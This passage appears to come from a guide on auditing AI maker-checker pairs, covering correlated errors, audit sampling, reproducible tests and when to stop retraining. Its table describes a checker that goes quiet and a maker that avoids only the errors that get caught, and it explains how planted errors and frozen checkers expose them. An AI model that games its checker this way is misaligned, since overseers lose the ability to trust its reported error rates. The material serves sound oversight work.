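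The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model was only 0.07. The smaller models were right only two-thirds of the time, so many of their objections would be false alarms, and sending them all to human adjudicators would overwhelm them. It is better to use a weak but different checker to guide the audit. For example, the team can audit 30% of the passed items the checker objects to and 5% of all other passed items, then weight the results to account for the different rates.

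Even a different type of system can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of automated judge, with three language models' answers to the same cases. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. One possible reason is that the written criterion clearly supported that answer and the human label departed from it. If so, the team may need to correct its written rules or its labels before adding another checker.

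Proving that two reviewers fail independently takes far more data than estimating how often they fail together. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and an AI in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, with an interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, while independent errors would coincide in 0.71%. A hospital might accept the AI only if an audit shows that the shared error rate is below 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. Even an independent pair would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most teams would do better to limit the rate of silent errors instead.

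### Later outcomes and reproducible tests

Some silent errors eventually show up as bug reports, refunds or reversed payments. These records are easy to collect and come from outside both agents. Their main weakness is delay. The British breast-screening study, for example, needed more than three years of records to find the cancers that its readers had missed. Many errors never surface, and those that do may be unrepresentative, since a customer who receives too little money will complain sooner than one who receives too much.

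Outcomes are more useful when combined with an audit. If the audit implies 300 silent errors a month and customers eventually report 120, they are reporting about 40% of them. The team can then track the number of reports between audits, and repeat the audit occasionally in case that share has changed.

Reproducible tests improve the verdicts. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* teaches a procedure in which one model writes a code change and a reviewer from another model family examines it without seeing the first model's diagnosis. When the reviewer reports a bug, the first model must try to reproduce the failure. It then either fixes the bug and adds a test that would catch it in future, or refutes the claim with evidence. If they still disagree about a serious problem after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides.

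When a test settles the dispute, the verdict depends less on who argues better, and the team can use the test again. If it checks a general rule, such as whether a payment's currency matches its invoice, the team can run it on everything the checker passed in earlier months. One dispute can then expose similar errors that neither agent caught. But good tests take time to write, and many faults, such as a confusing design or an unfair moderation decision, have no test. A test can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

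### When to stop retraining

No single measure tells all three cases apart and also distinguishes each from the start. The table assumes that the 100 planted errors match the mix of errors the maker made before training.

| | Start | A: maker improves evenly | B: checker goes quiet | C: maker drops only caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes per month | 1,150 | 825 | 490 | 818 |
| Errors in 1,000 audited agreements | 34 | 16 | 63 | 33 |
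| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Passed items that the original checker would flag | 0 | 0 | 660 | 0 |

The planted errors and the frozen checker expose case B quickly and with little effort. Only the audit can distinguish case A from case C, so a team that can't run a large audit every month should at least run one before and after each major round of training. Defects reported later provide a slower check on all these results.

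The team should stop retraining when disputes fall but the error rate in audited agreements doesn't. If that rate has risen, as in case B, the team should go back to the earlier checker. If it has stayed level, as in case C, the team should next add the errors the audit found to both agents' training data and see whether the next audit finds fewer.

Chance can make either pattern hard to recognise, so the team should choose its limit before it sees the results. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. If the interval includes the limit, they propose that the hospital check more cases or restrict where it uses the AI. With a limit of 2.5% on errors in passed work, for instance, the audit in case A would be inconclusive, because its interval runs from 1.0% to 2.6%. Another 500 items with the same error rate would bring the upper end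 just below the limit. Amoei and colleagues also recommend that named people have the power to pause the system and be required to order a new audit after every significant change to the model.
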